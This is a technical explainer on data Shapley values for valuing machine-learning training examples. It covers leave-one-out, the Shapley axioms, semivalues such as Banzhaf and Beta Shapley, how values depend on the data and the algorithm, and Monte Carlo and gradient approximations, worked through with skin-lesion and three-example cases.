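# Shapley values for valuing training data: definition, the reference set, domain adaptation and re-weighting

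## What does it mean to value a training example?

Data valuation gives each example in a machine-learning dataset a number for how much it helped or hurt the model trained on it. A photograph with the wrong label should get a low number, perhaps a negative one, and an example essential to the model's performance should get a high one. The best-known number of this kind is the data Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) adapted it in *What is your data worth?* from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among the people who earned it. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) use "data valuation" and "data attribution" as synonyms for "influence analysis".

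### Training, loss and score

Supervised learning starts from pairs: an input, and the output that somebody has decided is correct for it. The input might be a photograph of a mark on the skin and the output the name of the condition. A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, that turns an input into a prediction. The loss measures how wrong one prediction is. For a classifier it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it sits near zero for a confident right answer and grows large for a confident wrong one. Training is a search for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small over a set $S$ of examples:

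$$\hat\theta(S) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Each example $(x_i, y_i)$ contributes one term to the sum, but its effect on the trained model is hard to determine because training fits the parameters to all the terms at once.

Ghorbani and Zou hold that a data value makes sense only relative to a training set, a learning algorithm, and a score for the resulting model. They treat the algorithm and the score as black boxes. The algorithm takes any set of examples and returns a model, and the score takes any model and returns a number, such as the percentage of cases the model gets right. Together they define the utility function $V(S)$, which gives the score of the model trained on any subset $S$ of the training data. A data value depends on the training set, the algorithm and the score only through $V$. An "example" can also be a group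 of data points. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 health centres across the UK, treating all of each centre's patient records as one example.

### Three sets of examples

In an example from the same paper, Ghorbani and Zou wanted to train a classifier for seven kinds of pigmented skin lesion. Good training images are expensive because experts have to take and label them. Ghorbani and Zou instead searched Google Images for the name of each lesion and kept 165 results for each, or 1,155 images in all. They expected some of these images to be mislabeled, poor in quality or irrelevant. For expert images they used HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifier that dermatologists use. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) present the collection in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*. For the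 model, Ghorbani and Zou took a pretrained image network and trained only its last layer.

The 1,155 web images are the training set. To value them, Ghorbani and Zou scored each trained model on 400 of the expert images. These 400 are the reference set, the labelled examples that define what counts as a good model. Another 400 expert images are the held-out test set, used only to judge the final model.

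The third set is needed to judge the result because the values depend on the reference images, even though no model ever trains on them. Somebody who drops the web images with low values has picked the training data that does well on those particular 400 pictures, including their quirks and labelling errors, so a score on the same pictures will overstate how well the model does on others. Ghorbani and Zou set aside a separate group of patients in their cancer-prediction experiments for this reason, to avoid what they call indirect over-fitting.

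Papers use different names for the reference set, which causes confusion. Ghorbani and Zou call it a "test set", and many others call it a validation set. Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, call it the valuation set. In most of their experiments, they used 500 examples for training, 500 for valuing and 2,000 for the final test.

### Leaving one example out

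The obvious way to find out what an example is worth is to take it away and see what happens. The leave-one-out value of example $i$ in the full training set $D$ is

$$V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})$$

or, in words, the score that the model loses when it trains without that example. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the oldest and simplest measure of influence and trace it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 called it case deletion diagnostics. It takes $n+1$ training runs for $n$ examples, so 1,156 for the lesion images. That is feasible when only one layer learns and out of the question for a very large model.

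The results can be disappointing even when there is enough compute. With 400 reference images, accuracy changes in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, and removing one of 1,155 web images often won't change it at all. Larger networks also add noise, because two training runs on identical data can produce different models. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

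More precision would not cure the method's trouble with duplicates. Suppose that only one of the melanoma pictures in the web set is any good, and that the search happened to return it twice. Take away the first copy and the second still teaches the model what melanoma looks like, so the score stays put and the first copy gets a value of zero. The same goes for the second. Each is worthless by this measure, although losing both would do real damage. Liu (2020), in *Dealer*, makes this objection while designing a marketplace for data, where it would mean paying nothing to either owner. (His claim that the predictor does not change at all is a little too strong for models that minimise an average loss, because there a second copy doubles the picture's weight. But a small shift in the parameters need not change a single prediction.)

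Leave-one-out also undervalues points that are similar but not identical. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) gives an example with eight points in four clusters, which have three, two, two and one members. The model handles a cluster's region correctly as long as the training data includes at least one point from that cluster. Leave-one-out gives a positive value to the point that has a cluster to itself and zero to the other seven. Deleting those seven because of their zero values would lose three of the four regions. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that if every cluster has at least two members, every point gets zero. This is a serious defect because large datasets contain many near-repeats.

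### Training as a cooperative game

Leave-one-out measures an example's value only when it is added to all the others. Game theorists had met the same difficulty long before, when valuing people's contributions to a group. A cooperative game consists of a set of players, any group of whom can form a coalition, and a rule that gives the payoff each coalition could obtain by itself. The problem is to divide the whole group's payoff among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes his solution as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

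One of Shapley's illustrations has a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labour. Shapley compares his division with the competitive one, in which each peasant earns what the last worker adds when all the others are already in the field. If there are two peasants, and either could farm the field alone for a crop worth 1, the second worker adds nothing, so under competition both earn zero. This competitive wage is the leave-one-out value, and the peasants correspond to the two copies of the melanoma picture. Shapley's division gives the landlord two thirds and each peasant a sixth, because it also counts coalitions in which a peasant is the only worker.

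In machine learning, the training examples are the players and $V(S)$ is the payoff of coalition $S$. An example's marginal contribution to a given subset is the change in $V$ when it joins that subset. Its data Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all the orders in which the training data could arrive. Data values can be negative because a mislabelled image can make a model worse, whereas extra workers never reduce the crop in Shapley's farming example.

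Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it became a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. Economists had also used it to value private information, as *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) recounts, though with simple formulas for what the information was worth. In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou applied it to the data used to train models. Jia, Dao and colleagues did the same in parallel, in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019). They were building a system with a large American hospital in which patients would submit parts of their medical records to a data market and analysts would pay to train models on them, so they needed a way to divide the money among the patients. Later work such as *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*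 (2024) credits both groups.

### What people want the values for

Payment was thus one of the original motives, and finding bad labels is another. Ghorbani and Zou flipped the labels of 600 out of 3,000 training examples for a spam filter, and of 100 out of 1,000 images in each of two datasets. They then inspected the examples in order of data Shapley value, lowest first, and found the flipped ones early in all three cases. Ordering the examples by leave-one-out value instead worked reasonably well for one of the models and about as well as a random order for the other two.

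The values can also help decide which examples to drop and what data to collect next. To choose new data, Ghorbani and Zou valued 1,000 patients in a cancer-prediction task, fitted another model to predict a patient's value from the patient's record, and used it to rank 2,000 new candidates. The cancer predictor improved faster when they added the top-ranked candidates first than when they added people at random. Re-weighting keeps an example but multiplies its term in the training loss by its own weight. In the lesion case, they deleted the web images with negative values and weighted the rest by value, and accuracy on the held-out expert images rose.

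Data valuation differs from the use of Shapley values that most people in machine learning meet first, which is to explain a single prediction. In methods such as SHAP, the players are the features of one input, such as the age and blood pressure in a patient's record or the patches of a photograph. For the lesion classifier, SHAP would produce a heat map over one picture, marking the regions that pushed the prediction towards melanoma. The map might show that the classifier is responding to a ruler in the corner of the photograph. Data valuation would instead produce 1,155 numbers, one for each training image, and somebody who saw a very low value would go back to the web images to check a label. Both use the same formula, but data valuation takes more computation, because explaining a prediction usually means running one finished model many times, while every new coalition of training examples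 requires training another model.

### How far a value travels

The value of a training example may change if the algorithm, the score or the rest of the training data changes, and Ghorbani and Zou say explicitly that the values they assign are not universal. For instance, Jia (2020) points out in *What is my data worth?* that the record of a patient with a certain disease is worth more to a model that predicts that disease than to one that predicts another.

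Changing only the algorithm can make a valuable health centre look mediocre. Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 22 centres by value for ten cancer-prediction tasks, using three common types of model. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings from logistic regression and random forests scored about 0.52 on average. The rankings from logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier scored only 0.32, and for one cancer they were slightly opposed, at −0.17.

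This is a problem for anyone who hopes to pay people according to the value of their data. Ghorbani and Zou's paper opens with the prospect of fair compensation for individuals' data and asks how to compensate each of 1,000 patients. In the closing discussion, however, they write that they do not propose paying people exactly by their value, that privacy and personal attachment lie outside their framework, and that the values are more useful for insight. The later position is safer. Semmler and de Benito Delgado doubt that Shapley-based values should be used in data markets at all, because values computed from scarce data are unstable and most of them are so close together that noise can reorder them. Sellers may also have reason to be dishonest. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) considers a market where sellers report their own costs and are paid by leave-one-out or data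 Shapley value, and under either rule a seller has an incentive to misreport.

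## How does the Shapley formula divide the credit?

The data Shapley value of an example is an average of its marginal contributions, and the formula fixes how much each contribution counts. For a training set $D$ of $n$ examples, the value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over every subset $S$ that leaves $i$ out, including the empty one. The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of a given size that the other $n-1$ examples can form, so dividing by it gives the average marginal contribution at that size. The factor $1/n$ then averages over the $n$ possible sizes, from 0 to $n-1$. Each size therefore counts equally, even though there are far more medium-sized subsets than very small or very large ones.

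The other common form of the value uses orders. Put the training data in a random order $\pi$, add the examples one at a time, and record how much the score changes when $i$ arrives. If $P_i^\pi$ is the set of examples that come before $i$, then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ V(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(P_i^\pi) \right]$$

To see that the two forms agree, count the orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders and the examples after $i$ in $(n-1-|S|)!$ orders. The share of all orders is

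$$\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

which is the weight of $S$ in the first formula. Ghorbani and Zou print the subset form with an arbitrary constant in place of $1/n$, and their appendix says that setting it to $1/n!$ gives the random-order form. That is a misprint for $1/n$. With three examples it would halve every value.

### A case with three examples

Suppose that the task has two equally common classes, so a model with no training data is right half the time. The training set has three examples. Examples $a$ and $b$ are near-copies of each other, and $c$ is something different. The scores are:

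| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| $a$ alone, or $b$ alone | 0.7 |
| $c$ alone | 0.6 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.7 |
| $a$ and $c$, or $b$ and $c$ | 0.9 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.9 |

Either copy lifts the score from 0.5 to 0.7, and the other copy then adds nothing. Example $c$ adds 0.1 by itself and 0.2 once the model has seen $a$ or $b$. Three examples can arrive in six orders:

| Order | $a$ adds | $b$ adds | $c$ adds |
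|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $a, c, b$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $b, a, c$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $b, c, a$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $c, a, b$ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $c, b, a$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.167 |

The subset form gives the same answer. The average contribution of $a$ is 0.2 to the empty set, 0.15 to subsets of size 1 (0 when joining $b$, 0.3 when joining $c$) and 0 to the subset of size 2. The mean of these three averages is 0.117. For $c$, the averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.167.

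Leave-one-out uses only the subsets of size 2, so it gives 0 to $a$, 0 to $b$ and 0.2 to $c$. The training data raised the score by 0.4, so leave-one-out assigns only half of the improvement to the points.

### The four conditions

Game theorists justify the formula by listing what a fair division should satisfy and proving that only one rule satisfies the whole list. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, gives a recent statement of the theorem with four conditions. Applied to training data, they are:

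- Null player: an example that never changes the score, whatever subset it joins, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that make the same difference to every subset containing neither of them get the same value. This is why $a$ and $b$ tie.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, an example's value is the sum of its values under each. (This lets Ghorbani and Zou split a value into one part per reference example.)
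- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to $V(D) - V(\emptyset)$, the whole improvement over having no data.

"Efficiency" is a term from economics and doesn't refer to computing time. The Shapley value satisfies it because every order starts at $V(\emptyset)$ and ends at $V(D)$, so each row of the table above sums to 0.4, and the average of the rows does too. Many papers write the total as $V(D)$ alone, which would be 0.9 here. They follow a convention from game theory, where an empty coalition earns nothing. But a model with no training data usually scores above zero, so $V(\emptyset)$ must be subtracted. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) includes this subtraction in its statement of the condition.

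Other rules satisfy three of the conditions but not the fourth. Splitting the 0.4 equally, 0.133 each, satisfies all but the null player condition, because a useless example would still receive a share. Feys points out that people may want this in some settings, since a member of society who cannot contribute may still be entitled to something. That reason doesn't seem to apply to a useless training example, such as a blurred photograph. Crediting the examples according to one fixed order, say $a$, then $b$, then $c$, satisfies all but symmetry. It gives 0.2 to $a$ and nothing to its copy, only because $a$ came first.

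### What makes the Shapley value unique

In the 2019 preprint of their paper, Ghorbani and Zou list only the first three conditions: null player, symmetry and additivity. They state that any valuation satisfying these must be the Shapley value up to a constant factor, and that leave-one-out fails them. Both statements are wrong, and leave-one-out itself is the counterexample:

- If $i$ never changes the score, then $V(D) = V(D \setminus \{i\})$ and its leave-one-out value is zero.
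- If $i$ and $j$ make the same difference to every subset without them, they do so for $D \setminus \{i,j\}$ in particular. So $V(D \setminus \{j\}) = V(D \setminus \{i\})$, and their leave-one-out values are equal.
- If the score is a sum of two scores, the difference $V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})$ splits into the same two parts.

So leave-one-out meets all three conditions, but no constant turns its values of 0, 0 and 0.2 into the Shapley values of 0.117, 0.117 and 0.167. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, is another counterexample. It is the plain average of an example's marginal contributions over all $2^{n-1}$ subsets of the others. In the case above, it gives 0.125, 0.125 and 0.175. These aren't rescaled Shapley values, since $a$ is worth five sevenths of $c$ by Banzhaf and seven tenths by Shapley.

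A short proof of the theorem shows where efficiency comes in. Subtract $V(\emptyset)$ from every score. (This changes no values, because a constant score makes every example a null player.) What remains is a sum of simple pieces, one for each non-empty group $A$ of examples. The piece for $A$ adds a fixed amount $h(A)$ to the score whenever the training set contains the whole of $A$, and otherwise adds nothing. Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. For the three examples they are

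$$h(a) = h(b) = 0.2,\quad h(c) = 0.1,\quad h(ab) = -0.2,\quad h(ac) = h(bc) = 0.1,\quad h(abc) = -0.1$$

The $-0.2$ for $a$ and $b$ together is the redundancy between the copies, and the 0.1 for $a$ and $c$ is the extra benefit of having both. The conditions determine how each piece is divided. Examples outside $A$ are null players in the piece for $A$ and get zero. Examples inside $A$ are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts. By efficiency, those amounts sum to $h(A)$, so each member gets $h(A)/|A|$. By additivity, an example's total credit is the sum of its shares across the pieces, so the conditions allow only one division of the credit. Example $a$ gets $0.2 - 0.1 + 0.05 - 0.033 = 0.117$, as before.

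Without efficiency, the members of $A$ must still receive equal amounts, but nothing says how large those amounts are. Leave-one-out gives each member the whole of $h(A)$. Banzhaf gives each member $h(A)/2^{|A|-1}$. The three conditions therefore leave $n$ numbers free, one for each size of $A$, where the preprint allows for a single constant. The dividends also explain why leave-one-out treats duplicates so badly: it charges the full 0.2 of redundancy to $a$ and then charges it again to $b$. (Seven dividends go in and only three values come out, so quite different sets of scores can produce identical Shapley values.)

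The slip in the preprint may come from Shapley's original 1953 paper, which also has three conditions. Sobolev's entry on the Shapley value in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Under that version of efficiency, if only the members of a group $T$ ever affect the payoff, their values sum to $V(T)$. If $T$ is everybody, this is the efficiency condition above. If $T$ is everybody except one null player, the total is the same, so the null player must get zero. Shapley's three conditions therefore contain all four of the modern ones, but a list of three that starts with the null player condition is incomplete.

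The correction affects how strong the fairness argument is. The handling of duplicates is still a reason to prefer data Shapley to leave-one-out. But the claim that data Shapley is the only fair rule relies on efficiency, so anyone who makes it has to explain why the values should add up.

### Semivalues, or doing without efficiency

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) drop the efficiency requirement and characterize the rules that remain, which they call semivalues. Each semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight of a subset depends only on its size. Shapley's is the only efficient one. To fix the scale, they also require that if an example adds the same amount to every subset it joins, its value is that amount.

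Their theorem can be pictured by including each of the other examples in the training set independently with probability $t$, and measuring what $i$ adds. If $t$ is always 1, all the other examples are included and the result is the leave-one-out value. If $t$ is always one half, every subset of the other examples is equally likely and the average is the Banzhaf value. If $t$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average is the Shapley value. Any other distribution of $t$ gives another semivalue.

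*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) draws $t$ from a beta distribution, which has two parameters. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the data Shapley value, and raising the first, $\alpha$, shifts weight to small subsets. The table gives four semivalues for the three examples, with $\alpha = 4$ for Beta Shapley.

| Semivalue | Weight on sizes 0, 1, 2 | $a$ and $b$, each | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
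| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.425 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.117 | 0.167 | 0.4 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 0.173 | 0.133 | 0.48 |

Beta Shapley reverses the order and ranks the copies above $c$. It concentrates on small subsets, where $a$ is more useful than $c$ and $b$ is seldom present to replace it.

Dubey and colleagues consider efficiency a natural requirement for dividing something fairly, but not for describing a player's prospects in a game. Kwon and Zou make a similar point about machine learning. People who hunt for bad labels use only the order of the values, and multiplying all the values by 2 breaks efficiency without changing the order. The total therefore seems unimportant for ranking. Swapping one semivalue for another can still matter, as the last row of the table shows, so the choice needs a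 separate argument, usually one about noise.

Kwon and Zou observe that one more example makes little difference to a model that already has plenty, so marginal contributions shrink as the subset grows. Chance variation doesn't shrink as quickly. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, 10% of them with flipped labels, and compared the average marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled examples at each subset size. The averages were far apart at small sizes, but beyond about 150 examples their 95% confidence bands overlapped in every dataset. Data Shapley gives every subset size the same weight, including these uninformative ones. Kwon and Zou prefer to give most of the weight to small subsets.

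Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, focus instead on the noise between training runs on identical data. This noise arises because neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which processes the data in random batches. Wang and Jia valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out. Values this inconsistent are useless for picking out bad images, at least without averaging over many more training runs.

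Their remedy is to choose the semivalue with the largest "safety margin". This is the amount of error in the scores, taken over all subsets together, that a ranking can tolerate before two examples with clearly different values swap places. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. Intuitively, this is because Banzhaf spreads its weight evenly over all the subsets, so an error in one score has little effect. Shapley puts $1/n$ of its weight on the empty set and another $1/n$ on the set of all the other examples, and leave-one-out puts all its weight on that second set.

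The two remedies favour subsets of different sizes. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, nearly all subsets have between 450 and 550 members, so the Banzhaf value effectively measures what an example adds to half the data. Kwon and Zou recommend much smaller subsets. Wang and Jia's guarantee is for the worst possible error, which need not resemble the error that training produces. They chose to analyse the worst case partly because the real noise is hard to analyse. Neither paper shows that one semivalue is best for all purposes.

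The case for efficiency is stronger when the values determine payments. A buyer who gets an improvement of 0.4 doesn't want to be billed for 0.425 or 0.48. Dividing each Banzhaf value by their total and paying in proportion would fix this, but the divisor would depend on the scores, so additivity would fail. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total for every possible scoring rule must be identical, so Shapley is the only semivalue that always gives the right total.

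### The rest of the training data

Whatever the weights, the formula only measures what an example adds to subsets of one dataset. If $b$ is removed from the case above, $a$ no longer has a copy, and its value rises from 0.117 to 0.25, the average of the 0.2 it adds to the empty set and the 0.3 it adds to $c$. The value of $c$ falls from 0.167 to 0.15. Example $a$ was worth less than $c$ and is now worth more, although neither example has changed.

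Adding a null player, a point that never changes the score, does not have this effect. Wang and Jia (2023) prove in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* that it leaves the other points' Shapley values unchanged. A duplicate is not a null player, because it changes the score when it arrives before the original.

The rest of the data may explain an odd value among the UK health centres. Ghorbani and Zou found that the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the population as a whole, and diagnosed and healthy patients differed significantly in age ($p = 1.5 \times 10^{-6}$), but in Nottingham the difference was not significant ($p = 0.14$). Ghorbani and Zou suggest that Nottingham's patients weakened a pattern that the other centres supported. That is plausible, but the evidence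 is thin, because the training set had 3,180 patients, or about 145 per centre, and a test on so few people can easily miss a difference that shows up in thousands.

Dependence on the dataset is awkward for anyone who wants to trade data. A seller may compute a high value for an example within the seller's own collection, while the buyer already owns something similar. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, a 2020 paper by Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, addresses this with the distributional Shapley value. It replaces the particular dataset with the population from which the data came:

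$$\nu(z; m) = \mathbb{E}_{B \sim \mathcal{D}^{m-1}} \left[ \phi(z;\, B \cup \{z\}) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population's distribution and $m$ is a dataset size. The value of $z$ is its data Shapley value among $m-1$ other examples drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, averaged over many such draws. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* proves that this average equals the expected improvement from adding $z$ to a random sample from $\mathcal{D}$ whose size is picked at random from 0 to $m-1$.

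When the "model" is an estimate of the population's mean and the score measures its squared error, the Shapley value has an exact formula. Each point gets an equal share of the expected score, plus a bonus if it lies closer to the true mean than a typical point does, or minus a penalty if it lies farther away. The formula also gives a value for a point that isn't in any dataset yet, which the ordinary definition doesn't allow.

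Ghorbani, Kim and Zou also prove that similar examples get similar distributional values, and that an example's value changes little if the population changes little. Both results assume a learning algorithm for which swapping a training example for a similar one barely affects the score, which may not be true of a fully trained neural network. Because of the averaging, the value doesn't depend on which examples happened to be in the dataset, but it still depends on the population, $m$, the algorithm and the score. The same example may therefore be worth different amounts to a buyer with 100 examples and a buyer with 100,000.

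### The learning algorithm

The same example can help one algorithm and hurt another. In experiments on artificial data, Ghorbani and Zou point out that when inputs and labels have a curved relationship, points that help a neural network fit the curve may hurt a model that can only fit a straight line.

Values can differ even between two algorithms that produce the same final model. The Shapley formula uses a score for every subset, including tiny ones on which nobody would ever train, so someone has to decide how the algorithm handles those. Diehl and Wilson give the example of an ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a regularised version, which penalises large coefficients and therefore has a unique solution, or could treat such subsets as if they contained no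 data. Either choice is defensible, and neither affects the model trained on all 1,000 records. Software can also make this choice without the analyst noticing. Diehl and Wilson report that OpenDataVal, a public package for data valuation, ignores subsets with fewer than five examples by default.

The effect appears even with three examples. Suppose the analyst decides that one example is too few to train on, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ each score 0.5 alone. The values of $a$ and $b$ drop to 0.1 each, and the value of $c$ rises to 0.2. Example $c$ is now worth twice as much as $a$, up from 1.4 times as much, although the final model and the total of 0.4 are the same. The leave-one-out values don't change, because they don't use small subsets.

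This is an argument against Kwon and Zou's preference for small subsets, or at least a drawback of it. Small subsets have the clearest signal, but the analyst's arbitrary choices also matter most there. In the regression example, subsets of fewer than 100 records carry a tenth of the weight in the Shapley value, about a third in Beta Shapley at $\alpha = 4$, and practically none in Banzhaf.

In Ghorbani and Zou's comparison of the 22 UK health centres, agreement between logistic regression, the random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and the nearest-neighbour classifier varied widely from one cancer to another:

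| Models compared | Lowest rank correlation | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Random forest and nearest neighbours | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression and nearest neighbours | −0.17 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The paper's text gives the first average as 50.52, which is impossible for a correlation. The ten figures in its table average 0.518. Agreement between logistic regression and the random forest was highest for melanoma, at 0.80, and lowest for lung cancer, at 0.18.

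Two unrelated rankings of 22 centres would have a correlation beyond about 0.43, in either direction, only one time in twenty. The correlation between the logistic regression and random forest rankings passed that threshold for seven of the ten cancers, so their values are clearly related. The correlation between logistic regression and nearest neighbours passed it for only three. It is harder to say how much of the disagreement is due to the models, because Ghorbani and Zou don't report how well the rankings from a single model agree when they repeat the valuation with different patients. If that correlation were also around 0.5, the choice of model would explain little of the disagreement.

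## How are the values computed without training a model on every subset?

The example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ needed a score for each of its eight subsets. In general, $n$ training examples have $2^n$ subsets, and each one except the empty set needs its own trained model. Fourteen examples have 16,384 subsets, and the 1,155 web images of skin lesions have about $5 \times 10^{347}$. Every subset has some weight in the Shapley formula, so if the score is a black box, computing the exact values requires scoring all of them.

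*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) sorts the shortcuts into those that score fewer subsets and those that replace the score with something that takes less compute. Ghorbani and Zou proposed one of each in 2019.

### Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley

Averaging over a random sample of orders, instead of all of them, gives an estimate of the data Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou build their main method on this:

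1. Score a model trained on all the data, to get $V(D)$, and a model with no training, to get $V(\emptyset)$.
2. Put the training examples in a random order.
3. Add the first example, train a model, score it on the reference set, and credit the example with the change in score.
4. Do the same for each further example until the score is within a chosen tolerance of $V(D)$. Then credit all the remaining examples in this order with zero.
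5. Draw a new order and repeat. An example's estimated value is the average of its credits, and the procedure ends when the averages settle.

The truncation is the early stopping in step 4. Without it, the estimates would be right on average, but most of the computing time would go to large subsets, where one more example changes the score very little. The score is also noisy because the reference set is finite. To choose the tolerance, Ghorbani and Zou resample the reference set many times with replacement and measure how much one model's score varies. For a classifier that gets 30% of 400 images right, the standard deviation is about 2.3 percentage points.

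In the order $a, c, b$, the score reaches 0.9 after two examples, so there is no need to train on the third. In the order $a, b, c$, the second example adds nothing, but the score of 0.7 is still well below 0.9, so the procedure continues and assigns $c$ a contribution of 0.2.

When some of the data is bad, truncation can give a harmful example zero credit when it should get negative credit. The score may rise above $V(D)$ and then fall back as more mislabelled examples are added. The procedure stops the first time the score comes within the tolerance of $V(D)$, so any harmful example later in that order gets zero.

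Ghorbani and Zou compared the estimates with exact values on artificial datasets of 4 to 14 points, using logistic regression, and found correlations between 98.4% and 99.5%. Datasets this small don't really need the estimates, because their exact values can be computed. With 1,000 points there are no exact values to compare with, and each value is much smaller relative to the noise. Ghorbani and Zou also tested the truncation on artificial datasets of 100 and 1,000 points by computing only the first quarter of each order. The resulting values had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated ones. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the first quarter of an order takes only a sixteenth of the time needed for the full order, so the truncation is worthwhile for many purposes.

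How many orders are enough? Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, give a standard guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value after

$$T = \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

random orders, where $r$ is the width of the range of possible marginal contributions. For accuracy, that range runs from −1 to 1, so $r = 2$. With 1,000 examples, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 212,000 orders. Without truncation, that is 212 million trained models. And an error of 0.01 is not good enough: if the 1,000 examples together raise accuracy by 0.4, their average value is 0.0004.

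The guarantee covers the worst case, but real marginal contributions are rarely close to 1 or −1, so far fewer orders are enough in practice. Even so, *Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that Ghorbani and Zou's methods could handle about a thousand examples with logistic regression or a shallow network, but did not finish in a reasonable time on larger datasets or deep networks.

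Part of the problem is that each score helps to value at most two examples, the one just added and the one added next, as Wang and Jia point out. Jia, Dao and colleagues had proposed an alternative called group testing, which uses every score to estimate the differences in value between all pairs of examples. In theory, this cuts the number of scores needed from the order of $n^2 \log n$ to $n (\log n)^2$, but several studies found no clear advantage in practice. A subset gives no information about the difference between two examples if it contains both or neither, and with 1,000 examples only about 13% of the sampled subsets contain exactly one of a given pair. Sampling whole orders also measures marginal contributions directly, which keeps the variance down.

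### Gradient Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou's second method makes each score cheaper. It applies to models that learn by gradient descent, where training repeatedly moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Gradient Shapley starts each random order from random parameters and takes a single step per example:

$$\theta_j = \theta_{j-1} - \alpha \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\text{example } j;\ \theta_{j-1})$$

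Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The change in score after the step is the example's credit for that order. One order therefore takes one pass through the data and $n$ scorings, whereas the Monte Carlo method trains up to $n$ models per order. Ghorbani and Zou chose the learning rate that gave the best model after one pass, which was higher than they would use for ordinary training.

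They compared the results with the truncated Monte Carlo values:

| Data | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 100 points | Logistic regression | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Artificial, 1,000 points | Logistic regression | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Artificial, 100 points | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Artificial, 1,000 points | Neural network | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Breast cancer patients | Logistic regression | 0.86 |
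| Skin cancer patients | Logistic regression | 0.77 |
| Clothing images | Convolutional network | 0.62 |
| Flower images | Logistic regression on features from a pretrained network | 0.57 |

The Gradient Shapley and Monte Carlo values agree least on the image tasks. A correlation of 0.57 means one set of values accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. The neural network can't fully explain the gap, since the lowest correlation comes from a logistic regression. Some of the gap may be noise in the Monte Carlo values. Some must come from Gradient Shapley, because one pass leaves a model undertrained and the example being valued is always the last one to have changed the parameters. Still, Gradient Shapley found flipped labels about as well as the Monte Carlo method did, a task that only requires the bottom of the ranking to be right.

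### An exact formula for nearest neighbours

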